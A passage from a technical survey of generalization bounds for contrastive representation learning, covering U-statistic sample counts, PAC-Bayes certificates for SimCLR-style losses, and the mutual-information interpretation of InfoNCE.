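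Their tool is the U-statistic, the average of a function over all the tuples in a sample. With six points and $k = 1$, and ignoring labels for now, there are 120 ordered triples, but at most two can be disjoint. For each ordering of the six points, we can average the loss on the first three and the loss on the last three. Averaging these means over all 720 orderings gives the same number as averaging the loss over all 120 triples. Each mean combines two independent losses, so the overall average is at least as reliable as the mean loss on two independent triples, despite the overlaps.

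With labels, Nong and Ledent apply this argument to each class separately. For class probabilities $\rho(c)$, the gap is of order $1/\sqrt{\tilde N}$, multiplied by the complexity of the encoder class, where

$$\tilde N = N\,\min\left(\frac{\min_c \rho(c)}{2},\; \frac{1-\max_c\rho(c)}{k}\right).$$

This is roughly the number of disjoint tuples available for the worst-supplied class. The 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 form 11 trillion valid triples, but they count as only 2,500 independent tuples at $k = 9$ and 181 at $k = 249$. The required number of points here grows in proportion to $k$. This looks worse than the result of Lei and colleagues mostly because the units differ, since $n$ independent tuples use about $nk$ points.

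No one trains on trillions of tuples, so Nong and Ledent also bound the gap for $n$ tuples drawn at random from the pool, with reuse. This adds a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, so drawing more tuples from the same pool helps until the size of the pool becomes the limit. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a two-layer network on 100 disjoint tuples, then recombined the same points into a growing number of overlapping tuples. The recombined tuples soon gave better results than the disjoint ones, and close to those from training on every possible tuple. With artificial clusters of points, the number of points needed to reach a fixed gap grew linearly in both $k$ and the number of classes, as the bound implies.

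The rarest class drives up the required sample size. If one class has probability 1 in 100,000, the required sample is of order 100,000, even though that class hardly affects the risk. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, allow less precise estimates for rarer classes. This reduces the requirement to the order of $\max(k, C)$ for any class distribution in which no class has probability above one half, provided $N$ is at least of order $k^2$.

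For very many classes even $C$ is too large, and a second estimator avoids most of this cost. Let $L_{\text{all}}$ be the risk when negatives come from all classes, and $L_{\text{hit}}$ the risk when at least one negative must come from the anchor's class. The combination

$$\tilde L = \frac{L_{\text{all}} - p_{\mathrm{col}}\,L_{\text{hit}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{col}}}$$

approximates the risk without collisions. Neither part requires a separate accurate estimate for every class, and the leading requirement becomes $k/(1-p_{\mathrm{col}})^2$. The number of classes survives only in a term that the complexity of the network does not multiply. At $k = 9$, the factor $1/(1-p_{\mathrm{col}})^2$ is 6.7 for ten equally likely classes and 1.02 for a thousand.

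Nong and Ledent trained networks on reduced versions of standard datasets in which one class made up about half the examples. On the five rarest MNIST classes with $k = 7$, the new estimator reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93, compared with 0.25 for the old one. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 3$, the scores were 0.20 and 0.13. These datasets have only ten classes, so the results support the estimator more than the claim about very many classes. Balanced CIFAR-100 is closer to that case. On it, a small convolutional network with $k = 3$ scored 0.33 with the new estimator and 0.27 with the old one.

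### Counting comparisons

In *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) pose the question without reference to classes or network weights. They consider $N$ data points and triples $(x, y, z)$, each labelled with whether $y$ or $z$ is more similar to $x$. The label might come from a crowd worker or from the way a program built the positive pair. They ask how many labelled triples a learner needs to place the $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and use the distances to predict the labels of new triples.

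The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of triples for which the learner can reproduce every possible labelling by moving the points. For Euclidean distance, $y$ is closer than $z$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \big(f_i(x)-f_i(y)\big)^2 - \sum_{i=1}^d \big(f_i(x)-f_i(z)\big)^2 < 0.$$

The left side is a polynomial of degree 2 in the $Nd$ coordinates of the points. $T$ triples give $T$ such polynomials, and by Warren's theorem these have at most $(8eT/Nd)^{Nd}$ sign patterns. Reproducing every labelling requires $2^T$ patterns, which is impossible once $T$ exceeds about $7.3\,Nd$, because $2^T$ is then larger than this bound.

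For a fixed error rate, on the order of $\min(Nd, N^2)$ triples are therefore necessary and sufficient. The $N^2$ applies when the dimension is so high that the distances are effectively arbitrary. For 50,000 photographs in 128 dimensions, $Nd$ is 6.4 million, while there are more than 100 trillion possible triples. With $k$ negatives instead of one, the upper bound grows by a factor of $\log(k+1)$. If each negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by a factor of at least $1+\alpha$, about $N/\alpha^2$ triples are enough in any dimension, up to logarithmic factors, because a random projection to roughly $(\log N)/\alpha^2$ dimensions preserves all the comparisons.

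Alon and colleagues tested this theory on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with several contrastive losses. For a fixed number of samples, the predicted error rate approximated the measured one well. They take this as evidence that classical learning theory can be informative about deep networks.

However, the result covers only new comparisons among the same $N$ points, not new photographs. The learner can place each point freely and independently of the others, so what it learns about 50,000 photographs doesn't help it place the next one. Random augmentation makes this problem worse because each crop counts as another point, so $N$ has no natural limit. The theory also assumes that training finds the best placement.

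### Negatives as a way to estimate an average

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, obtain bounds that improve with $k$. They do so by changing the quantity that the training loss is supposed to estimate. Earlier work defined the contrastive risk as the expected loss with $k$ negatives, so each $k$ had its own target. Li and colleagues use a single target, in which every anchor meets the whole population of negatives:

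$$L_\infty(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x^+}\left[\tau\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\exp\left(\frac{f(x)^\top\big(f(x^-)-f(x^+)\big)}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

The training loss replaces the inner expectation with a mean over $k$ negatives and the outer one with a mean over $n$ anchors. Unlike InfoNCE, it leaves the positive out of the denominator, which matters little when $k$ is large.

The gap now has two parts. The outer error comes from having only $n$ anchor-positive pairs, and it is of order $1/\sqrt n$ by the familiar Rademacher argument. The inner error comes from having only $k$ negatives, and its size depends on whether anchors share them.

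In the supervised setting of Li and colleagues, each anchor has its own $k$ negatives. Chance errors then largely cancel across anchors, and what remains is a bias: the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of a sample mean is too low on average. To bound the bias, they write the logarithm as the solution of a one-parameter problem. For any random quantity $\Delta$,

$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\Delta/\tau} = \min_{\mu}\left\{\mu + \tau\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{(\Delta-\mu)/\tau}\right\} - \tau.$$

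Using $k$ negatives amounts to fitting the single number $\mu$ to $k$ data points. The objective is strongly convex, so replacing one negative moves the solution by an amount of order $1/k$, and the bias has the same order. The total gap is of order $1/k + 1/\sqrt n$.

In this self-supervised setting, all anchors share one set of $k$ negatives. An unrepresentative set distorts every term of the loss in the same way, so averaging over anchors does not remove the distortion. The inner error is then of order $1/\sqrt k$, and the total error is of order $1/\sqrt k + 1/\sqrt n$.

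In both settings, adding negatives reduces the bound until the inner error falls below the outer one, at about $k = \sqrt n$ with separate negatives and $k = n$ with shared ones. Beyond that, only more anchors reduce it. This agrees with practice better than the earlier bounds do, but part of the agreement arises because the target is defined as a loss with infinitely many negatives, so using more of them must bring training closer to it. The retrieval results below partly address whether that loss is a better target than one with few negatives.

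Li and colleagues tested the saturation with CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with captions. They used 6, 10 or 14 million pairs, and restricted the shared pool of negatives to between 1% and 100% of that number. Accuracy at classification and retrieval rose with the size of the pool, then levelled off at a size between $\sqrt n$ and $n$, nearer to $n$. The smallest pool, 60,000 negatives, was already 24 times $\sqrt n$, and accuracy still improved with larger pools, which rules out saturation at $\sqrt n$. But three datasets that differ in size by a factor of 2.3 are too few to establish how the saturation point scales with $n$.

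### Retrieval and similarity search

Does a low value of $L_\infty$ make an encoder useful? Li and colleagues answer for retrieval, where the system ranks stored items by their similarity to a query. Their retrieval score is the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative, with ties counting one half. They prove that any scoring function that minimises $L_\infty$ also has the highest possible retrieval score. The minimiser is

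$$s(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)} + g(x),$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of positives and negatives for $x$, and $g$ is any function of the query alone. For self-supervised pairs, the fraction is the density ratio. The best possible ranking orders items by this same fraction, and neither a logarithm nor a constant for each query changes the order.

This extends to imperfect encoders. If $L_\infty/\tau$ exceeds its minimum by $D$ nats, the retrieval score is within $\sqrt{2D}$ of the best. The scores define a distribution over items, proportional to $p^-(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\tau}$, and $D$ is the average KL divergence of the true $p^+$ from it. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence implies a small difference in probabilities, and so in the chance of ranking two items correctly.

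In the four-view example, the density ratios for view 1 as the query are 2, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Ranking by them gives a retrieval score of 0.7125, which is the highest possible here because positives and negatives overlap. Scores that treat views 1 and 2 as identical, and likewise 3 and 4, can come within $D = 0.0056$ nats of the minimum. The inequality then guarantees that the retrieval score drops by at most 0.106, and the actual drop is 0.0125. Since random ranking scores 0.5 and the maximum is 1, the guarantee is useless once $D$ exceeds 0.125.

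In this result, the training procedure defines which pairs count as positives. For pictures and captions, finding the matching caption is often the real task. For two crops of a dog photograph, the theorem concerns finding the other crop, and whether photographs of other dogs rank above those of cars depends on the density ratio. The minimum is also taken over all scoring functions, and an encoder with $d$ dimensions may be unable to express the best one.

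Whiteley connects InfoNCE to search with a finite collection. Draw $k$ items that played no part in training, and let a softmax search return each item with probability proportional to $e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}$, where $x$ is the query. An ideal search would return items in proportion to their density ratio $r(x,y)$. Whiteley proves that the InfoNCE risk, after subtracting $\log k$, differs from the expected cross-entropy between the ideal search and the learned one by at most

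$$\frac{4}{\tau k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)^2\big] + \log\left(1+\frac{e^{2/\tau}}{k}\right),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the data. For fixed $\tau$, both terms are of order $1/k$. The second disappears if the loss leaves the positive out of its denominator.

For the four views, the mean square of the density ratio is 1.66, and with $k = 249$ and $\tau = 1$ the whole expression is 0.056 nats, which is small enough to be useful. The expression is much larger for photographs. If there are $N$ equally likely photographs and a view's partner always comes from the same photograph, the density ratio is $N$ with probability $1/N$ and zero otherwise, so its mean square is $N$. With 50,000 photographs, the first term alone is about 800, and it is small only if $k$ is far larger than the number of photographs.

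### Numbers for a real network

At $\tau = 1$ with a batch of 250 pairs, a collapsed encoder's loss is only about 1 nat above the lowest possible loss. A bound can therefore certify that a network has learned anything only if the terms it adds to the training loss total less than this gap.

The contribution from a finite number of negatives can meet this standard. Li and colleagues bound the inner error for separate negatives by $2\tau e^{8/\tau}/k$ when representations have unit length, which gives 24 nats at $\tau = 1$ and $k = 249$. Whiteley's bound on the same error is $(e^{2/\tau}-1)^2/(8k)$, which gives 0.02 nats at the same values. If the negatives lie evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions, a second-order approximation puts the true error near 0.00002. At $\tau = 0.1$ the approximation gives only 0.002, but Whiteley's bound exceeds $10^{14}$, far above the trivial limit of $2/\tau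 = 20$. Whiteley also constructs an example in which some exponential dependence on $1/\tau$ is unavoidable as $k$ grows, so a better proof could not remove it entirely.

The contribution from a finite number of anchors is the greater obstacle. Whiteley's complexity term grows with the square root of the ratio of the number of weights to $n$. Unless the weights stay very close to their starting values, this term adds more than 1,200 nats at $\tau = 1$ for a network with 25 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-50, and the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Reducing it to 1 nat would take almost 2 trillion tuples. Whiteley acknowledges that the bound could be vacuous for wide or deep networks.

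Bounds that don't count weights have the same problem. For deep networks, the bound of Lei and colleagues contains the product of the norms of the weight matrices. With 50 layers, each of norm 2, this product is about $10^{15}$. Even without the product, the constants are too large. A class that contains only an encoder $f$ and its negative $-f$ has a true complexity of zero, because both give identical dot products and losses. Yet for 50,000 tuples and $k = 249$, their general theorem adds more than 200 nats.

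None of these bounds gives a useful guarantee for a network of the size people use. They are useful for what they imply about scaling, namely that the required number of independent tuples need not grow with $k$, that data can be reused, and that extra negatives stop helping at some point. Sharper constants would not be enough for a network that can fit random signs, because $2\mathfrak R$ is then as large as the loss. A useful guarantee has to depend on the particular solution that training found, for example through the distance between a distribution over its weights and one fixed beforehand.

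## What do PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee?

A Rademacher bound has to cover every encoder that training could have picked. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far training ended from a starting point fixed in advance. It applies to a distribution over encoders. Before looking at the data, we choose a distribution $P$ over network weights, the prior. After training we choose another, the posterior $Q$, which is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The guarantee concerns the average risk

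$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,[L(f_w)],$$

which is the expected loss of a network that draws fresh weights from $Q$ every time someone uses it. Despite the name, $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule.

### Change of measure

Suppose for now that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the $n$ training examples are independent. For one fixed encoder, Hoeffding's inequality says that $\hat L$ and $L$ differ by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Integrating over $t$ gives

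$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\varphi(w)}\big] \le 2n, \qquad \varphi(w) = 2(n-1)\big(\hat L(f_w) - L(f_w)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_S$ averages over training samples. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds when we also average over $w \sim P$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average of $e^{\varphi}$ under $P$ is at most $2n/\delta$.

That result is about typical encoders under $P$, but we want one about $Q$. For any $Q$,

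$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\varphi] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{\varphi}\big].$$

To prove this, write the average under $P$ as an average under $Q$ with weights $P/Q$. By Jensen's inequality, $\log\mathbb{E}_Q[(P/Q)\,e^{\varphi}]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi - \log(Q/P)]$, which is $\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]$ minus the KL divergence. Combining the two results, and using the fact that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, gives

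$$L(Q) \;\le\; \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The inequality holds for all $Q$ at once, so $Q$ can depend on the training data. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is 0.03 for a KL of 100 nats and 0.32 for 10,000 nats.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with centres $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction, the KL is $\|\mu_Q-\mu_P\|^2/(2s^2)$. A network that could fit random signs can therefore still have a small bound if this training run ended near the prior's centre. Nozawa, Germain and Guedj (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayesian Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* that the KL is also easy to compute, whereas the Rademacher complexity of a network involves a combinatorial problem. However, the guarantee covers only a network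 with noisy weights. A larger $s$ lowers the KL but may raise the loss.

### Choosing an encoder by its certificate

Nozawa and colleagues were the first to apply PAC-Bayes theory to contrastive learning. They kept the latent-class model of Arora and colleagues, with its independent tuples, and replaced the Rademacher term with a KL divergence. Their certificates use a version of the bound due to Olivier Catoni. For any $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance,

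$$R(Q) \;\le\; \frac{1-\exp\left(-\lambda \hat R(Q) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

Here $R$ is the contrastive zero-one risk, the probability that a random negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is, and $\hat R$ is its value on the training tuples. With a small correction to $\delta$, the bound still holds when we choose the best $\lambda$ after seeing the training data.

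They trained a network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, using labels to form the positive pairs and four negatives per anchor. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, minimised $\lambda n \hat L(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ for several values of $\lambda$, and chose among the resulting models in three ways.

| Model chosen by | KL | Training risk | Test risk | Certificate | Accuracy, 100 classes |
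|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss with random weights | 32,756 | 0.172 | 0.203 | 0.733 | 17.3% |
| Validation loss with mean weights | 30,894 | 0.170 | 0.197 | 0.718 | 21.4% |
| Certificate | 1,333 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.437 | 6.9% |

Ordinary contrastive training of the same network reached 22.5%, so the model with the best certificate was by far the worst classifier. Its training and test risks almost agree because it learned so little from the training data. The weight $\lambda n$ was 10,000 in that run, so an extra nat of KL was worthwhile only if it lowered the loss by at least 0.0001. In the other two runs $\lambda n$ was 100,000, and a reduction of 0.00001 was enough. The effect was milder on a second dataset, of sign-language recordings, where the model chosen by its certificate reached 23.2% accuracy and ordinary training reached 38.0%.

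Two of the three certificates in the table are above 0.5, the risk of choosing between the positive and a negative by coin toss. Nozawa and colleagues call all three non-vacuous because they are below 1, the highest possible risk. The third certificate, 0.437, does not carry over to classification because the latent-class inequality relies on a convex loss, and the zero-one loss is not convex.

### When examples share a batch

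SimCLR's tuples are not independent, because each photograph's views serve as negatives for the other photographs in the batch. In a batch of 250 pairs, replacing one photograph changes all 250 losses, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to their average.

One solution is to treat each batch as a single data point, since separate batches share no photographs. But the sample is then much smaller, because 10,000 photographs make only 40 batches.

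Nozawa and colleagues proposed a bound that does not require independent training examples. It replaces the KL with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the average of $(Q/P)^2$ under $P$, minus 1. For Gaussians of equal width, the $\chi^2$ divergence grows exponentially with the squared distance between the centres, while the KL grows only in proportion to it. The bound also contains $1/\sqrt\delta$ where the other bounds have $\log(1/\delta)$. On sign-language recordings in which neighbouring frames formed the positive pairs, the bound gave certificates between 2.2 and 141 for a risk that cannot exceed 1.

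Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar found two better solutions. Both keep the change of measure and repair the step that used Hoeffding's inequality.

### Bounded differences

The losses in a batch depend on one another, but the photographs are independent. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent inputs, provided that replacing one input can change the function only by a limited amount. If replacing one photograph changes the average loss by at most $G/n$, the rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

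$$L(Q) \;\le\; \hat L(Q) + G\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

To find $G$, replace one photograph in a batch of $m$ pairs. Its own loss changes by at most $4/\tau$, with $2/\tau$ coming from the numerator and $2/\tau$ from the denominator. Each of the other $m-1$ anchors has one negative replaced. The largest possible effect occurs when the old negative and all the other candidates point directly away from the anchor and the new negative coincides with it. The denominator then rises from $m\,e^{-1/\tau}$ to $(m-1)e^{-1/\tau} + e^{1/\tau}$. Adding everything up,

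$$G = \frac{4}{\tau} + (m-1)\log\frac{m-1+e^{2/\tau}}{m}.$$

For $m = 250$, this is $4 + 6.3 = 10.3$ at $\tau = 1$ and $20 + 1{,}118 = 1{,}138$ at $\tau = 0.2$.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment of van Elst and Ghoshdastidar, the certificate used 10,000 photographs, $\delta$ was 0.04 and the KL was about 13 nats, so the square root is 0.036. The bound adds 0.37 nats to the training loss at $\tau = 1$ and 41 nats at $\tau = 0.2$. The published certificates are 5.20 and 43.8, so the average losses on those photographs were about 4.83 and 2.65.

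Without shared negatives, $G$ would be $4/\tau$, so sharing multiplies the added term by 2.6 at $\tau = 1$ and by 57 at $\tau = 0.2$. Some of this increase may come from the proof, which adds up the worst cases for 249 anchors even though those cases cannot all occur in the same batch. In each case, nearly all the other vectors must point directly away from the anchor, and three vectors cannot all point directly away from one another.

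### Concentration of the negatives

The other solution replaces the sum over negatives in the denominator of the loss with its expected value. For a given anchor, the $m-1$ negatives are independent, so the sum of their exponentiated similarities is usually close to that value. After the replacement, each loss depends only on its own pair, so the losses are independent and an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies.

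Nobody knows the expected value, so the proof has to allow for error twice. It first replaces the observed sum with the expected one plus a margin $\varepsilon$, and then goes back to the observed sum, which adds a second $\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality for the negatives gives

$$\varepsilon = \left(e^{1/\tau}-e^{-1/\tau}\right)\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{2\alpha}\log\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how the proof divides up the probability of failure. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar found that 0.4 worked best.

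With 250 pairs and $\tau = 1$, the margin $2\varepsilon$ is about 164. The denominator is at least about 250 before the margin is added, so the margin raises the loss by at most about 0.5 nats. At $\tau = 0.2$, the margin is more than 10,000, far larger than the sum it is added to. But because it is inside the logarithm, it adds a few nats to the loss, compared with the 41 that bounded differences add.

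### What does "non-vacuous" mean here?

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest value the loss can take. For one anchor, that value is $\log(1+(m-1)e^{2/\tau})$, which occurs when the positive points directly away from the anchor and every negative coincides with the anchor. The table compares van Elst and Ghoshdastidar's certificates for CIFAR-10 with this maximum and with the loss of the collapsed encoder, which is 5.52 at every temperature. The second comparison is more useful because an encoder bad enough to reach the maximum is of little interest.

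| | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.7$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 4.95 | 4.64 | 4.26 | 2.71 |
| Certificate from bounded differences | 5.20 | 5.33 | 6.27 | 43.78 |
| Certificate from concentration of the negatives | 5.54 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 6.22 |
| Catoni's bound on whole batches | 7.10 | 7.56 | 7.96 | 9.45 |
| Bound of Nozawa and colleagues, adapted to SimCLR | 27.03 | 30.14 | 33.27 | 48.47 |
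| Collapsed encoder | 5.52 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 5.52 |
| Largest possible loss for one anchor | 7.52 | 8.37 | 9.52 | 15.52 |

At $\tau = 1$, the better certificate proves that the network has learned something. It guarantees a loss 0.32 nats below that of a collapsed encoder, which ignores its input. The test loss is 0.58 nats below, and the largest possible improvement is about 1 nat. At $\tau = 0.5$, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.03 nats. At $\tau = 0.2$, the best certificate is 6.22, which is worse than the collapsed encoder's loss. Yet probe accuracy was highest at this temperature, at 72.8%, compared with 63.5% at $\tau = 1$. The MNIST certificates follow the same pattern, with the best rising from 5.10 at $\tau = 1$ to 6.01 at $\tau = 0.2$.

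Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar applied the classical bounds to whole batches, which are independent, so the resulting bounds are valid. At $\tau = 0.2$ they are also below the largest possible loss, though none is below 5.52. But *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), a review that reprints many of these figures, counts only one of the bounds as non-vacuous at low temperature and describes the classical bounds as relying on a false assumption that all samples are independent.

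### A prior trained on 80% of the data

A KL of 13 nats is much smaller than the 1,333 to 32,756 in the earlier experiment, mainly because of the prior. The prior must be independent of the data used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other data. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar trained the prior on 40,000 of the 50,000 training photographs, then continued training on all 50,000 to obtain the posterior. They computed the certificate on the 10,000 photographs that the prior had not seen.

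Almost all the learning therefore happened before the stage that the KL measures. A KL of 13 nats means that the posterior is almost the same distribution as the prior. Its centre moved by at most 5.1 of the prior's standard deviations, measured over all the weights together. For comparison, in a network with a million weights, a random draw from the prior is about 1,000 standard deviations from the prior's centre.

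This makes the certificate resemble an ordinary evaluation on held-out data. At $\tau = 1$, the bounded-difference certificate adds 0.37 nats, and it would still have added 0.26 if the posterior had equaled the prior. The separate test set gives a tighter guarantee. Training didn't use those 10,000 photographs, so the bound needs no KL term, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the risk by $4.945 + 0.13 = 5.08$ at the same 96% confidence. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the photographs used for the certificate can also help train the network, so no separate test set is needed.

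In an earlier preprint, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar report that starting from a random prior led to poor convergence and weaker certificates. With all 50,000 photographs in the bound and a KL of 1,333, the smallest that Nozawa and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-100, the formula gives a certificate that would add 1.2 nats at $\tau = 1$. That is more than the difference between a collapsed encoder's loss and the lowest possible loss. A small certificate obtained with a trained prior therefore confirms that the first 80% of training generalised but does little to explain why. The network also had only seven layers, and extending the method to a ResNet-50 remains an open problem.

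### The zero-one risk and ties

The zero-one risk does not include the temperature $\tau$, so its certificates avoid the exponential factors. Replacing one photograph changes its own term by at most 1 and each of the other $m-1$ terms by at most $1/(m-1)$, for a total of at most 2, so the constant $G$ is 2. On CIFAR-10, the certificates fall from 0.129 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.093 at $\tau = 0.2$, and the measured test risks fall from 0.060 to 0.020.

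The certificates from concentration of the negatives are much weaker, between 0.329 and 0.367, because their error margin of 0.14 enters the bound twice. In the version that van Elst and Ghoshdastidar revised after review at a SIAM journal, one sentence reverses this order, although the table beside it is right. The earlier preprint has the right order in both places, so renumbering the theorems probably caused the mistake.

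A more serious problem is that a low zero-one certificate alone cannot rule out collapse. The definition counts an error only when a negative is strictly more similar to the anchor than the positive is, so ties are not errors. A collapsed encoder makes all the similarities equal, which gives it zero risk. If the prior were collapsed too, the encoder's certificate would be about 0.05, better than that of any trained network in the experiment.

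Counting each tie as half an error, as Li and colleagues do in their retrieval score, fixes this. A collapsed encoder then has a risk of 0.5, and the proof still works with the same constant. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network, so the published figures would probably change little. With ties counted this way, the bounded-difference certificates are the strongest guarantees in the experiment, at between 0.093 and 0.129 compared with 0.5 for a collapsed encoder.

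The guarantee is still about an easy task. With 249 negatives, a risk of 0.02 means that about five negatives on average are closer to the anchor than the positive is. It is also unclear whether the certificate can be used to choose a temperature, a use the preprint calls promising. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose as the certificate fell across all four temperatures. On MNIST, the certificate was lowest at $\tau = 0.2$, but the probe was most accurate at $\tau = 0.5$.

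Meggison, Zhou and Kabán (2026), in *Self-Certified Deep Metric Learning with N-Tuple Losses*, certify networks on a similar task, picking out the positive from a small tuple. A photograph may appear in many tuples, and they account for this overlap with a U-statistic, as Nong and Ledent do. The effective sample size is the number of photographs divided by $k+2$, the number of items in a tuple. They trained the prior on only 20% of CIFAR-10. With one negative per tuple, their best network erred on 17.2% of test tuples and had a certificate of 0.21 at 97.5% confidence.

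Their results for larger tuples are harder to accept. With two, three and four negatives, the certificates from the same training objective are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.23, but the test errors are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.41. A valid upper bound should rarely fall below the error it bounds, but here it does so three times out of four. The certificates may bound a different loss from the reported error. Another possible cause is that Meggison and colleagues chose difficult examples when building batches, which they note the bounds do not account for.

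### From the certificate to classification

To say anything about labels, the certificate has to be combined with an inequality between the contrastive and downstream risks. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar extend the result of Bao and colleagues to SimCLR. They drop conditional independence and assume only that both views of a photograph have the same label. For equally likely classes,

$$L_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{\tau} + L(f) + \log\frac{C}{m-1} + 2\log\cosh\frac1\tau,$$

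where $\sigma$ is the average distance between a representation and the mean of its class. The first and last terms grow quickly as the temperature falls. On CIFAR-10 the right-hand side is 3.27 at $\tau = 1$, 4.03 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 12.59 at $\tau = 0.2$. A second inequality, meant for low temperatures, reduces the last figure to 4.61.

A linear probe with all its weights set to zero gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image, so its loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The best probe's loss is therefore at most 2.30 on any encoder, even a collapsed one. All the bounds are above 2.30, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even with no spread within classes ($\sigma = 0$), the bound at $\tau = 1$ would still be 2.60 if the contrastive loss stayed the same.

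The low-temperature inequality can never do better than uniform guessing. At $\tau = 0.2$ it is

$$L_{\mathrm{sup}}(f) \;\le\; \sigma + \tau L(f) + \log C + 2\log\cosh 1,$$

and every term on the right is positive or zero. The right-hand side is therefore always above $\log C$. At higher temperatures the inequality can take a different form, $\log C$ plus $\tau$ times the right-hand side of the first inequality. That right-hand side is an upper bound on a cross-entropy, so it cannot be negative either. The improvement from 12.59 to 4.61 is real, but both numbers are above a limit that was known before training.

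The measured probe losses may be too high, which would make the bounds look tighter than they are. On the output of the projection head, van Elst and Ghoshdastidar report losses between 1.75 and 1.90 for CIFAR-10. For MNIST they report a loss of 1.48 for a probe that is 97.8% accurate, but a probe that accurate should have a loss well below 1. Their code may apply the softmax twice, in which case the lowest possible loss with ten classes is 1.46.

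Wasserer, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Surrogate Relation*, measure downstream loss by squared error instead of cross-entropy. They prove PAC-Bayes bounds for three other training losses, along with inequalities for the downstream loss that can be computed in practice. Two of the training losses, VICReg and Barlow Twins, use no negatives and prevent collapse by controlling the variances of features or the correlations between them. The third is the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE. They tested the results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. With ten equally likely classes, the baseline squared error is 0.9, the loss from giving every class a probability of 0.1.

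## Does contrastive learning work by maximising mutual information?

The best-known description of what a contrastive encoder learns, which generalisation bounds do not provide, came with InfoNCE. Two successive stretches of speech share content, such as the words and the speaker's voice, while much of the noise is local to each stretch. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore proposed maximising the mutual information between the representations of the two stretches, so that the encoder would keep what they share.

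In *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*, Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to text. They rewrote the training losses of skip-gram, an early word-embedding method, and of the language models BERT and XLNet as versions of InfoNCE in which the candidates are usually the whole vocabulary. They also observed that progress from one method to the next came largely from more powerful encoders. Because all these methods share the same bound, it cannot explain why some work better than others.

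### How much information do the four views share?

The mutual information of two views is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(x;x^+) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log r(x,x^+)\big], \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $r$ is the density ratio, and the average runs over positive pairs.

In the four-view example, where the ratios are 2, 1.6 and 0.2, the views share $0.5\log 2 + 0.4\log 1.6 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.374$ nats. If we record only the class of each view, the two classes agree with probability 0.9 and share $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.368$ nats, so almost all the information the views share is about class.

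Mutual information depends on which inputs an encoder maps to different points, but not on where those points are. Suppose an encoder places the views on a line in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. Each view has its own point, so the encoder keeps all 0.374 nats. But the classes alternate along the line, so the best single threshold classifies only three of the four views correctly. An encoder that maps views 1 and 2 to one point and views 3 and 4 to another keeps only 0.368 nats, yet a threshold can classify all four views correctly.

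### From the loss to a bound

Van den Oord and colleagues derived their bound in three steps. By Bayes' rule, each candidate is the positive with probability proportional to its density ratio. The lowest possible loss is therefore

$$L^* = \mathbb{E}\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{r(x,x^+)}\sum_{j=1}^k r(x,x_j^-)\right).$$

The density ratio averages 1 over independent negatives, so the next step replaces the sum by $k$:

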